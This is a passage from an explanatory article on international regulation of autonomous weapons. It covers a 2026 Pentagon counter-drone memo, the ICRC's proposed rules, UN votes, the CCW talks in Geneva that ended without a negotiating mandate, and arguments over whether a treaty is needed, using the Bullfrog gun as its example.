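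The reviewers may also be working in a hurry. A Hegseth memo of September 2026 called for faster approvals of counter-drone equipment, and Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, lists safety reviews among the delays the memo targeted. In a corrected version dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to JIATF 401. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, adds that completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The memo keeps the reviews in place, but a reviewer who asks for more time to consider people as targets must now expect the delay to be reported.

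### The Red Cross proposal and the UN votes

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war worldwide, proposed much stricter rules in 2021. It wants to ban autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people, and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or armed drones, and only in places without civilians. The ICRC would also limit how long and over how large an area they operate, and require that a person be able to step in and switch them off.

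The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon does, so its proposed ban would not cover a Bullfrog that fires only with an operator's authorization, even at a person. Under the ICRC's proposed rules, a supervised Bullfrog could shoot at drones in open country but probably not in an inhabited town. The rules would prohibit it from firing at people without approval, whereas the Pentagon's directive would allow this after senior review.

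Large majorities in the UN General Assembly have supported action on autonomous weapons through non-binding resolutions. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on them in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, and another a year later by 166 to 3. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for the latest one on 29 October 2026. The United States supported the 2023 resolution but voted against one in 2025.

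### The Geneva talks

The most important negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty has protocols on particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 countries considered the draft a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

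The experts adopted their report on 4 September, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records, but only after large cuts. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that American and Russian diplomats got many safeguards removed on the last day. Each side brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, according to Xinhua's summary, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The cuts included a requirement that the weapons work predictably and reliably. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI was also cut. That requirement is close to what ACS says Bullfrog's operators already do.

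In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027. Their proposal did not specify any prohibitions (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). The Peruvian diplomat who was due to chair the discussion suggested a slower timetable, with a draft by 2028.

The review conference opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday, 21 November, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of 2026. His disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

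*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night in detail. Around 2 a.m. the draft still contained the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but ABC News reports the same result.

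Support for binding rules was much broader than the conference's outcome suggests. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures.

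### The arguments over a treaty

The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons, so guidelines would be better than a treaty. Russia, India and Turkey take a similar position, according to *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026). Shooting a civilian on purpose is illegal whether a person or a computer aims the gun. Some American military leaders have also said that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do.

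A treaty would also be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell by looking at a Bullfrog whether it needs a person's approval to fire. A government could show them software that complies and load a different version in wartime. A badly written treaty could also ban useful defenses. For example, requiring a person to approve every target would outlaw the automatic mode on Phalanx.

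Supporters of a treaty reply that existing law restricts whom soldiers may attack but doesn't specify how much control a person must keep over a weapon. Le Poidevin reports that Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots also fear fatal mistakes by unpredictable weapons. National policies are a weak substitute for a treaty because a government can change them quickly and they don't bind other countries. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have ordered Bullfrogs, but Directive 3000.09 doesn't govern how their forces use them. It only requires foreign sales to go through the usual American checks on sharing technology.

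The American objections are much more convincing when the target is a drone than when it is a person, because a crew usually has far more time to check a person. Requiring approval before Bullfrog fires at people would therefore rarely hinder the Marines much. Compliance with such a rule would be hard to verify, but so is compliance with the ban on blinding lasers, which the United States joined in 2009.
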